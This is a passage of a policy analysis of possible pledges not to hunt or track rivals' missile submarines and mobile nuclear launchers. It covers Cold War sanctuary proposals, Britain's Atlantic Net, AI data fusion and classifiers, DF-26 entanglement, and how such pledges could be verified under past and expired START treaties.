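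In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, publicly proposed that missile submarines on both sides leave their "present extensive combat patrol areas" and stay within agreed limits. The White House called this "entirely self-serving". American submarines were safe because they could roam the oceans, and confining them would make them easier to find.

This objection did not apply to Garwin's plan, which kept hunters out of an area without requiring missile submarines to stay in it. Brezhnev's version would have protected Soviet submarines where they already were and pushed American ones farther from Soviet shores. Hayes suspected that Moscow wanted the second effect most.

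He therefore sketched what he called half a sanctuary. American anti-submarine forces would stay out of the Kara Sea (east of the Barents) and perhaps the northern half of the Sea of Okhotsk or the Sea of Japan. American missile submarines would remain free to go anywhere. In exchange, Washington would demand a large concession, such as cuts to Soviet land-based missiles. He doubted that Moscow would concede much, since it could already defend those waters fairly well.

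Soviet submarine sanctuaries also worried America's allies. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian defence official, warned that one in the Barents Sea could weaken Norway's part in NATO's surveillance of the area. It might also encourage Moscow to claim more of the oil, gas and seabed there. Japan could have raised a similar objection about the Pacific, where Washington was pressing it to spend more on defence against the growing Soviet fleet.

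Mikhail Gorbachev revived the idea of submarine sanctuaries in a speech at Murmansk in October 1987. Aleksey Arbatov, a Soviet arms control specialist, was promoting them at about the same time. *Zones of Peace*, a hostile account from the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submarine supporters, concedes that some Americans had proposed sanctuaries in meetings with Arbatov's delegations. The Canadian analyst Ron Purver also suggested them in the 1980s.

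That December, a Labour member of Parliament asked whether the British government would discuss limiting its submarine operations in the Barents and northern Norwegian seas if the Soviet Union limited its own in the eastern Atlantic. The defence minister Ian Stewart refused, saying that such limits would be very hard to verify and would probably harm the West, which depended more on the sea for defence and reinforcements (Hansard, 1987).

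American officials gave much the same reason. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy 1991) quotes the head of the US arms control agency, who argued that the United States lay between two oceans, needed freedom of movement to reach its allies and could not accept further limits on its navy. Tritten objected that sanctuaries for both sides would also reveal where Western missile submarines patrolled.

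It is unclear how much Moscow wanted an agreement. Brooks writes that Soviet negotiators made no serious attempt to limit anti-submarine warfare in nine years of talks on the first START treaty. He thinks this was because the Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles. The package of naval measures it presented at talks in Vienna in March 1989 mainly concerned exercises and incidents at sea. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gorbachev's Sly Naval Proposals* criticized the Soviet leader's Pacific proposals for leaving out the Sea of Okhotsk and concentrating on waters that mattered to the United States.

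Lacy thought Moscow might do better by offering something Washington wanted. The Soviet Union had between 260 and 280 attack submarines and the United States had 92. If both cut to 50 or 60, the Soviet Union would give up far more boats but would also reduce the threat to its bastions. Both navies would have resisted, and Soviet officials told him in 1990 that such cuts were unlikely soon. He also suggested that Washington could hold large exercises less often or farther from Soviet waters without signing an agreement.

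The end of the Cold War removed most of the pressure for a deal. In 1990 the IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, began a study to prepare for possible naval arms talks, but it closed the study when such talks seemed unlikely. In February 1993 Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet states, again called for zones free of anti-submarine warfare. Russia had not raised the matter in the START II negotiations, which had ended the month before.

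### What the 1972 agreement covered

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which aimed to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding or provoking each other. Lacy notes that the agreement was an American idea. Captains had to keep a safe distance, avoid disrupting the other side's formations and refrain from aiming weapons at passing ships. Ships exercising with submerged submarines had to display a warning signal.

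The agreement did not limit where a submerged submarine could go or which vessels it could follow, so an American boat could trail a Soviet missile submarine for weeks without violating it. In February 1992 the American attack submarine *Baton Rouge* collided with a Russian attack submarine in the Barents Sea. The Russian analyst Eugene Miasnikov took the accident as a sign that the United States might still be able to trail Russia's missile submarines. Brooks answered that such patrols made peace safer by helping Americans understand what Russian forces normally did.

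The 1972 agreement succeeded where the sanctuary proposals failed, partly because it required so little. Neither navy gained from collisions on the surface, and each could see whether the other was complying. Extending the rules to submerged submarines would have been much harder, because each crew would have to know where the other was to keep a safe distance, and a missile submarine survives by keeping its position secret.

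### The bastions today

Russia still keeps its northern missile submarines mainly in and around the Barents Sea. In the Pacific, its base near Petropavlovsk on the Kamchatka Peninsula opens directly onto the ocean, so submarines based there can avoid the narrow exits from the Sea of Japan. They can also use the Sea of Okhotsk, which Russian territory almost encloses.

*Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018), a paper from The Simons Foundation, a Canadian disarmament foundation, reported that Russia's Arctic missile submarines were patrolling more often and attracting more attention from American attack submarines. In another briefing, the foundation says that for most of the period since the Cold War, neither country had in practice threatened the other's missile submarines. If that is right, the two countries came closer to restraint without an agreement than they ever had through negotiation.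 But outsiders cannot see most of what submarines do, and the *Baton Rouge* collision shows that American boats were still working near Russia's northern bases in 1992.

The idea of a sanctuary has survived too. In 2009 Russian and American academics suggested that Russia keep its northern missile submarines in the Barents Sea and that American attack submarines stay out. Another proposal, from ACDIS, an arms control programme at the University of Illinois, would let other countries' conventionally armed ships enter a missile submarine's patrol zone but forbid them to trail the submarine.

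China may be following the Soviet Union in keeping its missile submarines in protected waters near home. Its older submarine missiles could not reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, but the US Defense Department has said that the newer JL-3 can reach it from waters near China. Submarines from Hainan would then have less reason to pass the islands where Japan and the United States can listen for them. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes the South China Sea as a bastion that is central to Chinese strategy, as the Barents Sea is to Russia's.

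According to the Hudson Institute, American submarines have so far been able to enter both bastions freely, but new sonars and seabed sensors will make this harder. The institute wants the navy to stop sending submarines in alone and to accompany them with ships, aircraft and drones that can jam sensors, act as decoys and find mines. In a war, such a force would be much easier to notice than a single quiet submarine, so the misunderstanding that Zhao fears would be more likely.

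The South China Sea would also make a poor sanctuary by Garwin's standards. He wanted zones away from merchant shipping and naval routes, and this sea is among the busiest in the world. Several countries also dispute China's claims there, and the Philippines and Vietnam might object, as Holst did for Norway, that an American promise to keep anti-submarine forces out would strengthen those claims. A promise not to trail Chinese missile submarines would avoid this problem, since American ships could still sail through the area.

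## Whether ordinary anti-submarine warfare can be left out of the pledge

A navy that promised not to hunt missile submarines would still have to hunt attack submarines, which can sink its ships, fire cruise missiles at its bases and threaten its own missile submarines. It would use the same microphones, aircraft, drones and software, which would sometimes find missile submarines too. No navy will give up ordinary anti-submarine warfare for a pledge, so the drafters would need a way to separate the two kinds of search.

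Strachan (2026), in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*, imagines a future search in which a large underwater drone and a field of seabed microphones both detect a submarine. The seabed network sends its report to floating buoys in bursts of sound that imitate background noise, while the drone releases a smaller drone to carry its report to the surface. A patrol aircraft combines the two reports into a track and prepares its torpedoes. Strachan does not specify the type of submarine, and every step would be the same if it carried long-range nuclear missiles.

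China and the United States both want to combine sensor data in this way. Chinese military writers call the AI layer of the Transparent Ocean network the "Deep Blue Brain". The testimony *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that the American military is seeking the same kind of fusion. American attack submarines would be among China's main worries in a war over Taiwan, so Beijing could fairly call its network ordinary anti-submarine warfare. Washington could describe its own network the same way.

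### What Atlantic Net is for

The purposes overlap closely in Britain's newest network. In November 2026 the government announced a £90 million investment in Atlantic Net, which will use drones, sensors and AI in the North Atlantic. The company Ocean Infinity will run it under the Royal Navy's direction. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) says the network will hunt Russian submarines and protect Britain's nuclear deterrent, undersea cables, energy networks and shipping routes.

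Britain has an immediate reason to want ordinary anti-submarine warfare left out of the pledge. In April 2026 it said that Russian submarines had spent more than a month in and around British waters, according to Fox and Lion's *UK invests £90m in Atlantic Net undersea defence* (2026). Russia denied this.

The network will concentrate on the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, south of Russia's bases on the Kola Peninsula. Forces News' *Atlantic Net* (2026) describes it as a tripwire that alerts British ships and aircraft. The navy should have a first usable version in September 2027 and cover three times the area by February 2028. The schedule has already slipped from late 2026, the target reported in Scott's *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner* (2026).

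Several kinds of submarine could pass its sensors. Russian attack submarines are the obvious targets, but Russia also has specialist seabed boats and diesel-electric submarines such as the *Novorossiysk*, which a British frigate escorted through the North Atlantic in October 2025. Russian missile submarines usually stay in their northern bastion, but if one came this far south, the sensors could detect it like any other submarine. They could also detect British, American and French boats.

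The Ministry of Defence's *Project Cabot* (2025), a notice to suppliers, says that AI will "triage" the sound recordings before naval staff analyse them in a secure operations centre. The resulting information will go directly to the commander ashore, according to the Ministry of Defence's *ATLANTIC NET* (2025). Warships and Astute-class attack submarines will then receive earlier warning of threats. Allison's *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* (2026) reports that the head of the Royal Navy has said allies will also benefit from the clearer picture. A British pledge would therefore need a rule about what allies could do with the information.

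Atlantic Net is the first phase of a larger programme, Atlantic Bastion. Naval News' *UK Takes First Acquisition Steps for Atlantic Net ASW ISR Capability* (2025) says the full programme will stretch from the Mid-Atlantic Ridge to the Norwegian Sea. It will link the drones to attack submarines, patrol aircraft and frigates, and to a "digital targeting web" meant to speed up decisions about what to attack. The navy also plans a very large underwater drone, the Type 93, which could carry weapons.

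Russian planners would see sensors moving closer to the Barents Sea and gaining faster connections to weapons, and would have little reason to judge the programme by its first phase alone. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, argue that a state may be unable to tell whether American forces are hunting its attack submarines, its missile submarines or both. They think underwater drones could make this worse, because a navy might use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk. Both arguments would apply equally to British drones.

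### What each pledge would change

The three model pledges would affect Atlantic Net's operators very differently.

| Pledge | What the operators could still do | What they would have to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| No targeting | Detect, identify and follow any submarine | Keep Russian missile submarines out of attack plans and rehearsals |
| No peacetime tracking | Listen across the gap and report chance detections | Stop following a contact, and stop updating its position, once they knew it was a missile submarine |
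| No AI fusion | Have naval staff analyse recordings; use AI to find other submarines | Remove any software meant to locate missile submarines, and perhaps any that finds submarines in general |

The no-targeting pledge would require almost no change from the operators. The main change would come later, when commanders used the targeting web to match weapons to targets.

The ban on peacetime tracking would be harder to apply. A network that listens all the time builds tracks automatically. If a submarine passed ten sensors, the software would join the detections into one route. To comply, the operators would have to turn this off for a single contact, but they might not know which one until they had followed it long enough to identify it. They could at least agree not to send a ship or aircraft after it.

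Whether the ban on AI fusion covered ordinary anti-submarine warfare would depend on the phrase "in order to locate". Britain could say that it built the software to find attack submarines, and carry on as before. Russia could reply that software able to find both attack and ballistic-missile submarines serves both purposes. Under Russia's reading, Britain would have to give up the AI sorting that Atlantic Net depends on, or at least have people do the work much more slowly.

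### A filter for missile submarines is also a detector

Britain might try to program the network to ignore missile submarines, but its sound classifier would have to recognize them first. Engineers would train it to distinguish missile submarines from other boats, using recordings of both. For each new contact, the classifier would estimate the probability that the sound came from a missile submarine, and discard the contact if that probability was high enough. A programmer could use the same estimate to hunt missile submarines by keeping those contacts instead.

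Engineers could avoid using recordings of missile submarines by teaching the classifier only what attack submarines sound like and having it discard every other contact. But it might then discard a new type of Russian attack submarine, or an old one with a damaged propeller. No navy would leave the discarded contacts unexamined, and an analyst who examined them would also find the missile submarines.

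The navy would want a very accurate filter, because a poor one would hide submarines it needs to find. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network detects 40 foreign submarines in a year, four of which carry long-range nuclear missiles, and that the classifier labels 90 per cent of each group correctly. It would discard about seven contacts as missile submarines, and about half of those would be other submarines that the navy wanted to find. If it labelled 99 per cent correctly, it would discard about four, and fewer than one in ten of those would be mistakes.

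An accurate filter requires recordings of foreign missile submarines, which a navy gets by following them or placing sensors where they pass. A pledge against tracking would stop the navy from collecting more. As Russia introduced new submarines and refitted old ones, Britain would gradually lose the ability to recognize the ones it had promised not to track. A rival could also fool the filter by fitting an attack submarine with a loudspeaker that played the sound of a missile submarine.

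In a war, the same classifier could help a commander tell the two kinds of submarine apart and avoid sinking one with nuclear missiles by mistake. A pledge that stopped navies from training software to recognize missile submarines could therefore make accidental attacks on them more likely. It would be safer to let navies keep the software and restrict what they do after an identification.

Britain also needs the network to protect its own missile submarines. A Russian attack submarine might wait outside the Scottish base and follow one to sea, and Britain needs sensors along the route to detect it. Removing them to reassure Russia would expose the whole British nuclear force. The Center for Maritime Strategy similarly argues that the United States has little incentive to accept limits on underwater drones, because it wants to hide its own submarines while exposing its rivals'.

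The network's operators would also have to avoid chasing British submarines. They could train the software to recognize these submarines or tell the operations centre where the submarines were. Either choice would put another copy of some of Britain's most closely guarded information in a system that a private company helps to run.

### Conventional missiles that may be nuclear

The same problem exists on land with China's DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and has a range of about 4,000 kilometres. In a war over Taiwan, American forces hunting for conventional DF-26s would also find launchers belonging to China's nuclear force.

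Acton and colleagues call such connections between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. Weapons can be entangled because they look alike, share a base or depend on the same radars and communications. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) examines what happens when a state cannot tell before launch whether a rival's weapon is nuclear or conventional. A warhead is small, and the missile or a bunker usually hides it from satellites.

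According to Acton, the most reliable way to know whether a DF-26 is nuclear-armed is to follow each missile continuously from the moment its crew loads the warhead. A ban on tracking nuclear launchers would forbid this. But to keep a promise to spare nuclear DF-26s, the United States would first have to track every DF-26 closely enough to learn which ones were nuclear.

Weaker clues may also indicate whether a launcher is nuclear. If it met a vehicle that carries nuclear warheads, analysts would have good reason to think it was. China has also tended to put nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, so a launcher's home base may reveal its role. Acton estimates that launchers from brigades with similar missiles could mix if the brigades' bases were less than 400 kilometres apart and each launcher travelled up to 200 kilometres. In 2020 he found only one pair that might be close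 enough.

Even this clue may not work for the DF-26. Popular Science's *China’s ambiguous missile strategy is risky* cites a 2017 report from Chinese state television as evidence that one brigade, at Korla in western China, already operates the missile in both roles. If other brigades do the same, knowing where a launcher came from will not show which role it has.

A small campaign could easily hit nuclear forces. If 100 of China's roughly 300 DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role, and American forces destroy ten without knowing which are which, the chance that all ten are purely conventional is less than 2 per cent. Beijing might see the attack as the start of a campaign against its nuclear weapons. Acton thinks China could respond by fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles, making nuclear threats or, in the worst case, using a few nuclear weapons despite its promise not to use them first.

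China may also have less time to discover a mistake than it once did. According to a December 2025 Pentagon report, summarized in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China has radars and satellites that would let it launch on warning. The danger would be greatest if American forces attacked the launchers with ballistic missiles, since Chinese officers would have only minutes to judge what those missiles carried.

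Better image recognition would not solve this. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American analysts identified conventional Soviet cruise missiles at four coastal sites. Nuclear missiles with almost the same airframe were still in their crates, and the analysts assumed these were conventional too. The Soviet Union had sent about 80 nuclear warheads for them. Software that generalizes from known launchers could make the same mistake even with sharp images.

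A pledge that covered every missile that might be nuclear would protect about 200 conventional launchers along with the 100 nuclear ones, and it would reward China for mixing them. The Diplomat (2020) calls the DF-26's ambiguity an intended feature. Chinese experts generally deny that Beijing planned it as a shield. Bin Li and Zhao agree, but Acton quotes them as saying that China now finds the mixture useful and is reluctant to end it.

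Russia mixes its forces even more. Acton finds that Russia separates few of the aircraft and ground-launched missiles that can play either a nuclear or a conventional role. A chapter in a Carnegie Endowment volume attributes basing the two kinds of forces together to cost and administrative convenience. If so, separation would be easier to discuss than if Russia wanted to cause confusion, but Russia would still have to pay for it.

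### Four possible dividing lines

A pledge could separate ordinary searches from forbidden ones by place, behaviour, target or purpose. These distinctions would be hardest to apply in a conventional war near a bastion. Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting over northern Norway. Russian attack submarines fire cruise missiles at Norwegian airfields from the Barents Sea, where Russia's ballistic-missile submarines are also on patrol, and NATO wants to stop them.

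A geographic rule would keep foreign anti-submarine forces out of the bastions. It would work well for Atlantic Net in peacetime. The Greenland–Iceland–UK gap is far from the Barents Sea, so Britain could watch for attack submarines entering the Atlantic without approaching the main Russian patrol area. The rule would constrain later phases of Atlantic Bastion only if Britain wanted to place sensors beyond the Norwegian Sea.

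In the war over Norway, however, the same rule would give Russian attack submarines a safe place to fire from. NATO could try to shoot down their missiles or attack their bases, but bombing a base that also serves missile submarines could alarm Russia even more than hunting submarines at sea. NATO would probably abandon the rule as soon as it began losing airfields. A rule based on location also wouldn't protect a missile submarine that leaves the bastion, and it would work poorly for mobile launchers because China's nuclear and conventional missiles may share the same roads.

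A pledge that limited behaviour would allow navies to do more. A navy could detect and identify a missile submarine anywhere but could not follow it for longer than, say, two hours. If Atlantic Net picked up a Russian missile submarine by chance, a patrol aircraft could check the contact and leave. The navy would learn that the submarine had entered the Atlantic, which it has good reason to want to know, but would not keep a weapon within range of it.

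A network of sensors can get around a time limit of this kind. Suppose a submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour past a line of sensors 10 kilometres apart. No sensor would detect it for much more than an hour, but ten of them would record a journey of 100 kilometres. The rule would have to limit how long the whole network could track a submarine, including with data from allies.

During the war over Norway, a limit on trailing would hardly matter. John Aitken, a former deputy director of submarines in the Royal Navy, told Forces News that whichever submarine makes contact first will probably win. A crew that fires on first contact does no trailing, so it could sink a Russian missile submarine without breaking the limit.

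The third possibility is to protect any submarine or launcher that carries strategic (long-range nuclear) missiles. This would work when those submarines and launchers are easy to identify. A British crew that recognized a Russian missile submarine would have to leave it alone, even in the Barents Sea, but could attack the submarines guarding it. On land, Acton thinks American analysts should normally be able to tell China's older nuclear DF-21A from conventional versions of the missile in satellite pictures. American forces could therefore attack the conventional versions and spare the DF-21A, as long as the satellites still worked and China had not disguised the launchers.

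A distinction between nuclear and conventional forces would fail for weapons with two roles, such as China's DF-26 missile and Russia's attack submarines, which carry nuclear and conventional cruise missiles. A rule limited to strategic missiles would cover neither. Moscow might still react strongly to losing nuclear weapons aboard attack submarines, but if the rule covered those submarines too, NATO could hardly fight Russia's navy.

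Even a clear definition would not help a crew that had detected only a faint sound. Suppose NATO submarines attack 12 unidentified contacts during the war, and each has a one in ten chance of being a missile submarine. The chance that they attack at least one missile submarine is about 72 per cent. Requiring crews to identify each contact before firing would reduce that risk, but they would have to wait, and probably move closer, while the other submarine might be preparing to fire.

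States could make this rule easier to follow. Acton suggests that China, Russia and the United States declare which types of missile and aircraft are nuclear, conventional or both, and privately discuss the visible differences between them. There is a small precedent from 1978, when American officials could not tell whether Soviet MiG-23 aircraft in Cuba were a version with a nuclear role. Cuba published clear photographs the following February, and the CIA concluded that the aircraft were not that version. Settling the question took about three months, but a navy at war might have only minutes to do so.

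The last option is to draw the line by purpose. A state could search for anything as long as it kept the results out of plans to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Britain could run Atlantic Net unchanged, sending its data to a maritime commander to protect cables and ships but not to anyone planning a nuclear strike. The United States could look for DF-26s to protect its aircraft carriers. This is the easiest line for navies to accept, because it would hardly change their daily work.

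A pledge that left out ordinary anti-submarine warfare would also protect missile submarines least in a war over Norway. NATO might sink one with an ordinary torpedo while trying to make the Barents Sea safe for its own ships, without any nuclear plan. Russian leaders would see only that they were losing missile submarines. A government could also switch overnight from protecting its ships to hunting missile submarines, because the same commander would already have the data.

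A pledge could combine some of these lines. In peacetime, navies would keep out of the bastions and stop following any missile submarine they identified elsewhere. In war, they could enter a bastion to fight attack submarines but could not fire on a vessel they had identified as a missile submarine. Atlantic Net could keep operating at the gap, subject only to a limit on how long its operators kept a track. The wartime rule would be much more demanding, because a crew in the Barents Sea would have to accept a greater risk of being sunk while it made sure that its target was not part of Russia's nuclear force.

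## Whether anyone could tell that the pledge was kept

A state that made the pledge would keep searching for other targets, so its rival would have to judge from outside whether the search also covered nuclear forces. The rival could watch the satellites, ships and aircraft that collect the data, but not the computer processing that combines the data to locate a submarine or launcher.

Arms control has never required perfect verification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has in the past considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. For this pledge, the test would be how far a secret search could go before anyone noticed, and how long the threatened state would then need to adapt.

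### What an outsider could see

The ratings below are rough judgements. Nobody has measured these chances, and they would vary from place to place.

| Activity | Likely observer | Chance of detection | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and radar satellites | Governments and amateurs who track orbits | Very high for the satellite, low for what it is looking for | Mapping; watching conventional forces |
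| Survey ships | Coastguards and ship-tracking companies | High | Science; planning cable routes |
| Seabed arrays | Navies that watch cable-laying ships | Moderate during laying, low afterwards | Protecting cables; finding attack submarines |
| Patrol aircraft | Radar operators on nearby coasts | High | Finding attack submarines; sea rescue |
| Trailing submarines | The crew they are following, or its escorts | Low | A chance encounter |
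| Drone fleets | Satellites in port; fishing crews and coastal sensors at sea | High in port, low at sea | Ocean research; mine clearance |
| Training data | Spies and insiders | Very low | Learning to avoid sinking a missile submarine by mistake |
| Models | Spies and insiders | Very low | Recognizing ships and vehicles in general |
| Data-fusion centres | Satellites for the building; spies and insiders for the work | High for the building, very low for the work | Ordinary military intelligence |

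A state can't hide a satellite's orbit, but the orbit shows only which places the satellite passes over. A satellite that can photograph China's missile brigades can also photograph its airfields.

Seabed networks take years to lay, and their owners sometimes announce them. Britain, for example, has published the purpose, general location and timetable of Atlantic Net. But Russia still would not know where each sensor was or which contacts the operators chose to follow.

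Trailing is the hardest physical activity to detect, because a good follower makes very little noise. If Russia did hear an American submarine behind one of its own, complaining would reveal how well Russian sonar worked, so Russia might keep quiet. The United States would then face no consequences for breaking its promise.

### Why data fusion leaves so few traces

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Center for a New American Security study of when limits on military AI might work, observes that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one. A helicopter with new sonar software may likewise look the same as one with the old software. Nobody watching the RIMPAC exercise from a distance could have told when a crew retrained SensorMAX.

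Software that could be used to break the pledge often has a real and innocent use. An army can search satellite pictures for air-defence vehicles with almost the same program it would need to search for missile launchers. An engineer might only have to add examples of a launcher and a new label to redirect it.

Such a search might need little of the computing power in a large data centre, which has tens of thousands of AI chips. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, or roughly 38 trillion pixels at a resolution of half a metre. Suppose a recognition program needs 500 billion calculations for every million pixels, and an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. One chip could then search a picture of the whole country in about 13 hours, and a server with eight chips could do it in less than two.

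This secrecy matters less if the other side could respond quickly. At sea, a search that threatened a whole fleet would also need many new sensors or attack submarines, which rivals would probably notice. On land, new software and existing pictures might be enough, and no outsider would see the change. Launcher crews could respond within hours with nets and decoys, but they would have to use them routinely, without waiting for proof that someone had broken the pledge.

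### Rules that outsiders could check

One remedy is to write rules that do not depend on software. CNAS suggests limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a vehicle's size or endurance. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because outsiders could not easily tell which carried nuclear warheads.

States could keep all large underwater drones out of named waters, whatever their purpose. CNAS finds that complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and bombing cities allowed some uses, and they collapsed in wartime. A size limit would also be easier to check than a limit on what the drones can do. Outsiders could see how big the drones at China's 2025 parade were, but not whether they worked.

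Drones are much harder to see once they leave port, but searching a large area would require many of them. If defenders and fishing crews had a 2 per cent chance of finding any given drone in a year, they would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten drones and a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of 200. A few drones could probably escape notice, but a fleet big enough to threaten all of a rival's submarines probably could not, unless it stayed outside the named waters.

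A proposed rule for satellites is a possible model for keep-out areas. A report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) proposes that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites a minimum distance from one another's high-altitude satellites. Some of these satellites warn of missile attacks or carry military communications, so an approach could look like preparation for nuclear war. The idea is practical because governments can track such satellites. A zone centred on a missile submarine would reveal its position, so a zone at sea would have to cover a fixed area large enough for the submarine to hide in.

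Russia would be responsible for spotting intruders in its own bastion. If its forces needed 20 days on average to find an American submarine there, they would have about a 78 per cent chance of finding one that stayed a month, but only a 22 per cent chance of finding one that left after five days. A keep-out area would therefore discourage long hunts more than short visits, and it would not restrict long-range sensors outside the boundary.

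States could also notify one another when they deploy sensors. Exact positions would help a rival avoid the sensors or cut their cables, but totals for each sea would reveal less. The Carnegie report suggests a similar compromise for cruise missiles. Russia and the United States would exchange confidential totals twice a year without saying what any particular ship carried. If Britain reported its seabed sensors this way, Russia would learn that the network had spread into the Norwegian Sea but not where the sensors were.

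Moscow could not confirm that the British totals were complete. The same weakness applies to the Carnegie report's proposal that China and the United States declare how much weapon-usable nuclear material they hold. The report describes a full check as functionally impossible, so each government would have to decide whether it was better off with information it couldn't confirm.

A visible difference in the equipment can sometimes show whether a pledge is being kept. American missile-defence sites in Europe use launchers adapted from ones that fire cruise missiles from ships, and Russia worries that the sites could fire cruise missiles too. The Carnegie report suggests that the two countries look for external features that would rule this out. If they found any, satellites or an inspection of the outside could be enough to check the launchers. Otherwise, Russian inspectors might have to look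 inside some of them.

A patrol aircraft has no external feature that would stop its crew from finding a missile submarine. The closest equivalent might be batteries too small to take a drone into a rival's bastion, the defended waters where the rival keeps its missile submarines.

### Inspecting software and relying on insiders

Inspectors could examine a data-fusion centre, but its owner could change the software as soon as they left. CNAS suggests that continuous monitoring might one day detect such changes. It also warns that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and make other states assume the worst.

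Even a simple test could expose secrets on both sides. To find out whether British software could recognize a Russian missile submarine, Russian inspectors would need to play it recordings of one, which would be ideal for training a better detector. Britain would not want Russia to learn how faint a sound the British network could detect. CNAS thinks future methods might verify what software does without exposing its private details, but the inspectors would still not know whether Britain kept another version elsewhere.

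Nuclear inspectors have better tools than anyone checking a pledge about AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The detectors measured neutrons, so experts on both sides could check the results against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test exists for AI. Methods for working out what happens inside a neural network have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

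Better tests of AI models would help verify the pledge only if it restricted what the models could do. Most possible wordings restrict how people use the models, and two governments with identical models could use them quite differently.

Audits of computing use have a similar limit. CNAS notes that a few companies and countries control key steps in making advanced chips, which might allow governments to limit access to the chips or keep track of very large computing centres. This could help with a rule on training the biggest models, but it would probably miss a launcher search running on a handful of servers. To catch that, auditors would need detailed records of what military computers do, which no military is likely to give a rival.

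The most direct evidence might come from someone inside the programme. Suppose 200 people knew about a secret search, and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would expose it that year would be about 87 per cent. If AI took over most of the analysis and only 20 people needed to know, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent.

A pledge that relied on whistleblowers would also restrain Washington more than Beijing, because an American analyst could go to a congressional committee or a newspaper, while a Chinese one would have far fewer safe options. Spies could make up some of the difference, as the Walker ring did for Moscow, but a government that learned of a violation from a spy might stay silent to protect the source.

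### Counting launchers without following them

The pledge could also make other arms control harder. To verify a limit on mobile missiles, a state has to find and count the launchers, and the images and software it uses to do this could also help it track them. Depending on its wording, a ban on using AI to combine data from different sources might forbid the counting too.

The first START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, made mobile launchers easy to count at their bases while letting them hide elsewhere. Each side had to keep its road-mobile launchers in declared areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Seven times a year, the other side could ask for the launchers at one base to be displayed. The host then had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and bring the launchers at least halfway out, and had to leave them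 there until 18 hours after the request so that satellites could photograph them.

A single request could cover no more than a tenth of the force, so the host never had to show all of it at once. For Russia's present 198 launchers, that would mean at most 19 at a time and 133 in a year.

Launchers on routine movements had to stay within a larger deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres. Knowing which area they were in would not have been enough to target them. If a 100-kiloton warhead reaches as far as Li assumes, covering the entire area would take about 7,600 warheads, nearly five times as many as New START later allowed each side to deploy. The launchers were much more exposed at their bases, where one such warhead could destroy all ten in a declared area.

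In a crisis, the treaty let either country send out all its launchers for as long as it liked and suspend inspections, displays and most notifications until they returned. Much of the checking could therefore stop when hiding the launchers mattered most.

START also banned interference with national technical means, such as blinding a satellite, and banned concealment that hindered verification. But it made an exception for covering launchers, for example with netting, at their bases and in deployment areas.

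Some of the counting did not rely on satellites. Each mobile missile had a unique identifier, and each side could station monitors at the factories where the other made such missiles. After an exercise, inspectors could visit a base and check that the launchers there, plus those still away, did not exceed the declared number. These methods showed how many missiles existed without revealing their positions in the field, so they would fit with a pledge not to track them.

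The displays would be less suitable today. In the 1990s, a satellite that photographed a base could not follow the launchers for long after they left. Commercial satellites now pass several times a day, and analysts can use software to try to find where the launchers went. START also required each side to show the other's inspectors each type of mobile launcher it had, and the photographs and measurements from such exhibitions could now help train recognition software.

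A new treaty could allow counting launchers at their bases and forbid following them beyond the gate. A shared monitoring centre could hold back its pictures for a day or two, because a count stays useful for months while a launcher's position may be useless to an attacker within an hour. But each government would still receive images from its own satellites straight away.

### What has been left since February 2026

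START expired in 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, had fewer special rules for mobile missiles. The New Paradigms Forum article *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* criticized the new treaty for setting no limit on the spare missiles that could accompany a launcher into the field. START had capped such missiles and banned systems for rapid reloading.

New START kept inspections, data exchanges and exhibitions of new weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the two sides made 18 inspection visits a year before the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025, it offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

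The satellites are still available, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that much of the monitoring already relied on them and other national means. American officials used such means, without inspections, to judge that Russia might have slightly exceeded its warhead limit for part of 2024.

But New START's ban on interfering with those satellites, including by dazzling or jamming them, ended with the treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Jamming or dazzling them might protect Russia's launchers better than an American promise not to look for them, but it would leave Washington less sure how many launchers Russia had and more inclined to assume a high number.

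*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes a way to check compliance with a new agreement without visits. States would keep New START's limits, resume notifications and use military or commercial satellites to monitor each other's forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the proposal builds on the SALT II treaty of 1979, which also relied largely on national technical means. Since the satellites would have to count mobile launchers, any pledge not to locate those launchers would need an exception for monitoring under the agreement.

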